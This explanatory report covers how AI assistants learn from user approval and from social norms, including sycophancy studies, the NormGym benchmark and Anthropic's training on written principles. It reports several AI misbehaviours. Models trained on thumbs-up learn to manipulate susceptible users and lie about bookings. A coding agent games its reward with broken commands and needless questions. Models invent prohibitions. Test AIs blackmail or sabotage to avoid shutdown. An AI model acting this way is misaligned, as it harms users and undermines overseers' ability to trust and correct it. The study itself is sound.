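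A model can get more thumbs-up by treating users differently. Suppose two users in 100 reward encouragement and the other 98 reward sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone gets two, but a model that can tell the users apart gets all 100. A personalized tutor needs the same skill, but here the model uses it on people whose approval is a poor guide to their interests. Using hired raters is somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

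Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were the same as before training.

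The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that one of their situations, in which users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience, was unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on real people because of the cost and ethical problems. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward behavior that harms them, which is more plausible than most users doing so.

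### Liking a conversation and benefiting from it

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write a message to the partner that the user sends unchanged.

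Another language model classified the conversations. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations, most often because the assistant validated what the user already believed. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them.

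The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

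The drop in ratings after people acted is partly a product of the method, since the researchers identified some of these cases by users' expressions of regret. People who rate conversations are also not typical of all users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the risky conversations didn't score worse, as they should have if users had noticed and disliked the risks.

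Rewards based on hired raters may be less exposed to the problem. Sharma and colleagues used an ordinary reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented messages. The share of risky replies did not change much. That is better than raw approval would suggest, but the reward model did not correct the problem either.

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from differences between people who seek it and people who don't. In one of the Stanford experiments on sycophantic advice, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Those who got a sycophantic assistant felt about 25% more in the right than those whose assistant disapproved of what they had done, and were about 10% less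 willing to make amends. They still liked their assistant more than the other group liked theirs. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of the flattered group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

Another of these experiments, with 804 people, varied tone separately from content. Delivering the same verdict in a warm or a neutral style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Meta's exclamation marks may therefore be fairly harmless in this respect, unlike telling users that they acted well. A heart doesn't show whether a user liked a reply's warmth, its verdict or both.

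Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter (Stanford University, 2026), yet participants often described the sycophantic assistants as objective, fair or honest.

Flattery can also affect people over longer periods. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group felt better understood by the assistant but were slightly less satisfied with their contacts with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. The analysis suggests that their satisfaction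 was lower because the assistant made them feel almost as understood as friends and family did.

In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging assistant tended to praise its objectivity. A company that followed users' choices would therefore have moved towards the flattering assistant, even though it had left users slightly less content with other people.

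### Why developers still use these signals

Despite these problems, reactions from users have advantages. They cost almost nothing to collect, cover whatever people use an assistant for, and come from the people it is supposed to serve. A hired rater who reads a conversation about someone else's divorce can judge whether the advice is sound, but has less idea whether its tone was welcome. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped the company discover within days what its own tests had missed.

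That suggests using such signals more readily to find faults than to set goals. Developers can investigate a sudden rise in complaints, whereas rewarding an assistant for approval reinforces any behavior that gets it. The distinction is only partial, because developers who keep releasing whichever version gets the fewest complaints are also selecting for approval, though more slowly.

A later signal, such as whether someone still thinks the advice was good a week afterwards, could be a better guide. OpenAI favors giving more weight to longer-term outcomes, as do Sharma and colleagues. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as whether users stay are much harder to predict from a reply, because many other things affect them in the meantime. Staying also isn't the same as benefiting, as the people who preferred the flattering assistant show.

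Human feedback was still central to training assistants in 2026, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers had added other methods, such as generating training examples from written principles. Some companies had also begun to learn from users almost continuously. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described how it trains its coding agent on what users do. According to Daily Dose of DS's summary, Cursor computes rewards from signs such as whether users keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply, retrains the agent, checks it for faults and can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

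Keeping an edit is a better sign of benefit than a click, because programmers have to work with the code afterwards. But the agent found ways around this reward too. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, it learned to issue broken commands to avoid bad scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and a question earns nothing. If the agent has only a 30% chance of getting a difficult edit right, trying it loses 0.4 points on average, so a question scores better even when the request is clear. People comparing single replies tend to undervalue questions, but this reward overvalued them because it penalized bad edits and not interruptions.

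## Learning a community's unwritten rules: the NormGym test

A heart or a thumbs-down records one user's opinion of one reply. But many rules of good manners are shared by a group, and a newcomer has to learn them from how its members behave and whom they rebuke. Li and colleagues give the example of a new employee at a care home, who must find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when they can change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. A care robot would have to learn these unwritten rules too.

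NormGym, published in November 2026, tests whether a language model can learn a community's unwritten rules. Earlier tests mostly covered familiar norms that a model could have learned from its training text. NormGym's rules are deliberately arbitrary, so no model can have learned them in advance.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

The test takes place on a grid that represents one of ten public places, such as a café, a bank or a library. The model controls a newcomer in a group of six to ten agents, whose shirts show which of three social groups they belong to. At each step the newcomer can move one square or wait. Its task has two parts, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It can break the community's rule, but if it does, a red X appears on it for one step as a sanction that everyone can see.

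| Family of rules | Number | What makes a move acceptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when the agent moves | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the agent stands in relation to others | The queue starts one step to the left of the counter, then runs straight back |
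| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

The learning phase lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. At each step the model receives a picture of the scene and a list of positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the rule and its confidence in that guess. One of the other agents ignores the rule while the rest follow it, so the model can also learn from seeing another agent sanctioned.

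The model then keeps its last guess and goes through three new episodes in the café and three in a different place. Li and colleagues arranged these so that the shortest route always breaks the rule, so a model cannot pass by luck. Their main measure is joint success, which requires the newcomer to finish both parts of the task within 100 steps without ever breaking the rule.

The newcomer earns 10 points for each part of the task and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each breach. One breach therefore cancels the reward for the whole task, so the newcomer can't gain by accepting the penalty.

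### One rule from start to finish

Suppose the hidden rule is that nobody may leave by the bottom door. The learning phase might go like this:

1. The newcomer takes a seat. Several customers who are sitting beside the bottom door walk across the café and leave by another one.
2. A customer in an orange shirt leaves by the bottom door and gets a red X. The model writes that orange shirts may not use that door.
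3. The newcomer, in a green shirt, leaves by the bottom door and gets a red X too. The model now writes that nobody may use it.
4. Another newcomer comes in with the same memory, and the model tests its guess until the 200 steps run out.

In the test, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave by any door. If the seat is 12 steps from the entrance, 4 from the bottom door and 10 from the right door, leaving by the bottom door scores 20 − 1.6 − 20 = −1.6 points. Leaving by the right door scores 20 − 2.2 = 17.8.

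An attentive learner could have avoided the breach in the third step. If some of the customers who took the long way round wore green or blue, the rule probably didn't apply only to orange shirts.

### How the models did

The table gives joint success in the café, in percent.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
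| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Best person for each rule | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its tasks, so it failed mostly by breaking rules and seldom by failing to finish the task. In places it had not seen before, its joint success fell only to 51.3%, which suggests that it had largely learned a rule rather than a route through the café.

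The human score of 88% shows that people can solve the test, but it isn't fair to compare it with the models' scores. Fifty people tried two rules each, from a subset of 25, and Li and colleagues counted only the best of about four results for each rule. An average person might score considerably lower. Each model had only one learning phase per rule, so small gaps between models may be luck.

The paper does not cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so its scores are not an upper limit on what AI can do.

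Standard reinforcement learning did badly even with a million practice steps for each rule. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, one learner completed every task in the café but achieved joint success only 6.7% of the time. When they restored the penalties, joint success rose to 8.0%, but task success fell to 10.7%. The learner waited on more than half of its steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the episodes. Designers of driving rewards keep crash penalties small because they fear this kind of inaction.

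### Learning from one's own sanctions

The models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking rules and being sanctioned. Their guesses improved most after their own sanctions, less after someone else's, and barely at all when others behaved well. Most people in the study said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

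In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had decided that agents must not move within a distance of six of anyone in another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves, and none was sanctioned. Even in a community that punished half of all breaches, ten in a row would go unpunished only about once in 1,000 times. The model kept its belief until step 96, when its own move received a red X.

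The design of the test may explain part of this. The instructions told the model in words when it had been sanctioned, and its memory kept a record of up to five of those steps after they had dropped out of the recent history. When another agent was sanctioned, the model saw only a red X in the picture for that step. A fairer test of whether models neglect other agents' sanctions would record both kinds the same way. This difference would not explain the 173 moves, though, because the model received everyone's positions in writing.

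Models also invented rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were additions that the true rule did not contain or imply. For one queueing rule, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Such additions may not lower the newcomer's score, but an assistant that invents prohibitions will be needlessly cautious or slow.

A habit can look like a norm, as when everyone at a hot beach eats ice cream. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol merely copied what others did. They took eight rules it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still scored 100% on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it mistook the pauses for signs of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the real rule about a door.

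The researchers also tried to teach the skill to a small model with 4 billion parameters, training it on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. The model practiced choosing acceptable moves and judging whether another agent's move broke the rule. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. When the model trained on only one of these exercises, joint success was 2% or less. The model learned the exercises fairly well, judging other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, but in live episodes it still hardly changed its guess about the rule after watching others. The result may not hold for larger models.

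Learning is also easier in NormGym than in a care home because the rule never changes, every breach draws an immediate and unmistakable sanction, and nobody shows displeasure for unrelated reasons.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

A different approach builds the use of other people's behavior into the learner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, start from the assumption that everyone in a community follows the same rules while pursuing their own goals. Their learner has a list of candidate rules and asks how likely people's behavior would be under each one. For two rival rules A and B,

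new odds of A over B = old odds × P(behavior if A holds) / P(behavior if B holds).

To estimate these probabilities, the learner works out how good each action would be for the person, subtracts a penalty if the action breaks the rule, and applies the exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use for feedback.

For example, a customer is sitting beside the bottom door of the café. Leaving by that door earns them 3 points, leaving by the more distant right door earns them 1, and breaking a rule loses them 4. At first, the learner assigns equal probability to two rules.

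| Candidate rule | Value of bottom door | Value of right door | Chance of taking the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody may leave by the bottom door | −1 | 1 | 88% |
| B: nobody may sit at the bottom left | 3 | 1 | 12% |

If the customer takes the right door, the probability the learner assigns to rule A rises from 50% to 88%. A second customer who does the same raises it to 98%, even though nobody has broken a rule or received a sanction.

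This partly answers the objection that people who obey a prohibition do nothing an observer could see. When someone takes a longer route, an observer can infer that something ruled out the shorter one, but only if the observer knows what the person wanted. For example, someone watching a silent assistant at a funeral can't tell that it is holding back a question.

If a third customer leaves by the bottom door, the probability of rule A falls back to 88%. But suppose the learner also considers sanctions, and 95% of breaches but only 5% of acceptable moves get a red X. If the third customer gets one for leaving that way, the probability of rule A instead rises to about 99%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include sanctions in their experiments, but they point out that a sanction would be evidence for a rule as well as a reason to obey it.

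The NormGym test placed the method in a simulated world where agents pick apples beside a river that gradually gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land". A learner watched them and considered 68 candidate rules. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the true rules. Methods that learn habits from sanctions, without representing rules, had needed millions of steps for similar tasks.

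However, only 32% of the rules the learner accepted were true. Some false ones overlapped with true ones, because the learner updated each candidate separately, without accounting for whether another rule already explained the behavior. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners never let more than 55% of the river get dirty, so the learner accepted a rule that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. The learner also tended to miss a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which it treated as evidence against the rule.

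The method's main advantage over the language models in NormGym is that its designers gave it the list of candidate rules and a model of how the world works. Someone entering a care home has no list of 68 possible rules and must first think of the right one. Language models are good at suggesting possibilities, so a system could use one to propose rules and a Bayesian program to weigh them.

### Keeping the rules in explicit form

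An agent can use a rule it has learned in two ways. It can turn the rule into a reward or a habit, or it can store it as a statement about what it must, may or must not do. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, chose the second. ("Deontic" refers to duties and permissions.) Their learner watches well-behaved shoppers in a simulated supermarket and draws three conclusions:

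- If every shopper it has seen in a given situation did the same thing, that action is obligatory there.
- If shoppers did different things, each of those actions is permitted.
- Anything it has seen nobody do is forbidden.

The learner then practices its task by reinforcement learning, using only the actions that remain. When it had to find the shopping baskets, only one action remained at 278 of the 349 possible starting squares, so it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. It broke no norms while learning. An ordinary learner on a full shopping trip broke norms more than 50 times per episode early in training, even though the reward signaled breaches to other agents in the study.

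Comparing whole shopping trips also let the learner find more general rules, such as that a shopper must at some point have a basket and must pay. An agent that stores such rules can justify its actions by saying "I had to pay before leaving the store", which it could not do from a list of reward weights.

The clean record is largely due to the setup. The demonstrators were trained programs that behaved well, and every action had its expected effect, so a learner that only repeated their actions had little chance of making a mistake. If something unexpected puts the learner in a situation no demonstrator has been in, it has no permitted action. It also treats the quickest route to the baskets as a duty, and much of what it learns is useless in a shop with a different layout. A robot in a corridor would constantly run into these problems, because people rarely stand in exactly the same places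 twice.

### Being told the rule

The simplest way for an agent to learn a rule is to be told it. When Li and colleagues put the hidden rule in GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, and from 20.8% to 91.7% for the oddly shaped queues. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the rule rather than from being unable to follow it. In the study of pedestrians and cars, researchers found a similar benefit when they wrote three principles of coordination into language models' instructions.

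*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns norms from ordinary sentences. It records the behavior, the place, whether the behavior is acceptable and how common it is. The last two need separate entries because "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal" can both be true. A learner that only watches people could easily confuse what is common with what is acceptable.

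Their system can also combine conflicting advice. Suppose a bus driver says passengers may eat on the bus and a friend says they should not. The system gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 undecided in case the speaker is wrong. It then multiplies the weights and discards the combination in which both speakers are right:

- Eating is optional: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Eating is unacceptable: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
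- Undecided: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing by the total of 0.19 gives 47%, 47% and 5%. The system correctly reports a conflict, but it gives the friend's statement as much weight as the driver's. Olson and Forbus recorded the source of each statement so that a later version could weigh some statements more heavily.

The system recognized all 100 sentences about norms in a test set and mistook four of the 135 other sentences for ones about norms. It then answered every question about what it had been taught. The test was small, and the researchers had written the system's rules for interpreting sentences by hand. A modern language model would handle far more varied wording.

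The system can still misinterpret rules, as one of the paper's examples shows. When told "Walk in the hallway", it learned that walking in the hallway is obligatory. A teacher who says this to children means that they shouldn't run, and doesn't mind if a child stands still. People leave out most of what they mean when they state a rule, because they expect the listener to know why it exists.

### Training on written principles

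Developers can also train a model on a written account of how it should behave, instead of adding a rule to its instructions each time. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values Anthropic wants its assistant to have, and plays a large part in the assistant's training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. These acts are far more serious than bad manners, but the experiments bear on the general question of whether it is better to show a model what to do or to explain why. The figures are for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

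| Additional training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same advice without the rewriting | 19% |

Training on advice worked even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in these examples. Models trained on cases resembling the test did well on it but did no better on a broader audit of their behavior, where the model trained on advice did best. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

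Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. The evidence supports this, but the answers containing reasons were also more carefully written, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the careful writing. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know exactly why some of the methods worked.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This more sober assessment is compatible with the earlier account, which reports the methods that generalized best. The earlier account also describes how Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost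 entirely of chat, did not prepare it to behave well when it used tools. Similarly, a model that has learned to be considerate in conversation may be careless when it manages someone's calendar.

### Words beside numbers and reactions

People can also convey preferences about manner in words, rather than through numbers that designers write by hand or through simple feedback. Words handle exceptions well. A user can say "don't interrupt my meetings unless we're trying to schedule something", whereas LookOut would need another set of numbers. Stating a rule in advance can also keep an agent from breaking it the first time.

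To tell an agent a rule, somebody has to know it and be able to put it into words, which is hard for norms such as how close to stand. The residents of a care home may notice a rule about the television only when a newcomer breaks it. A stated rule also won't cover every case, and an agent may misapply a rule it knows. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 15% of the time on rules about procedure and allocation, even after Li and colleagues had told it exactly what those rules were.

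An agent can also tell the people around it what it has guessed. In NormGym the model wrote down its guess at every step, but nobody in the café could read it. If a bystander had seen GPT-5.6 Sol's note at step 40 about keeping away from other groups, they could have corrected it in one sentence, and the model would not have had to wait 56 steps for a sanction.
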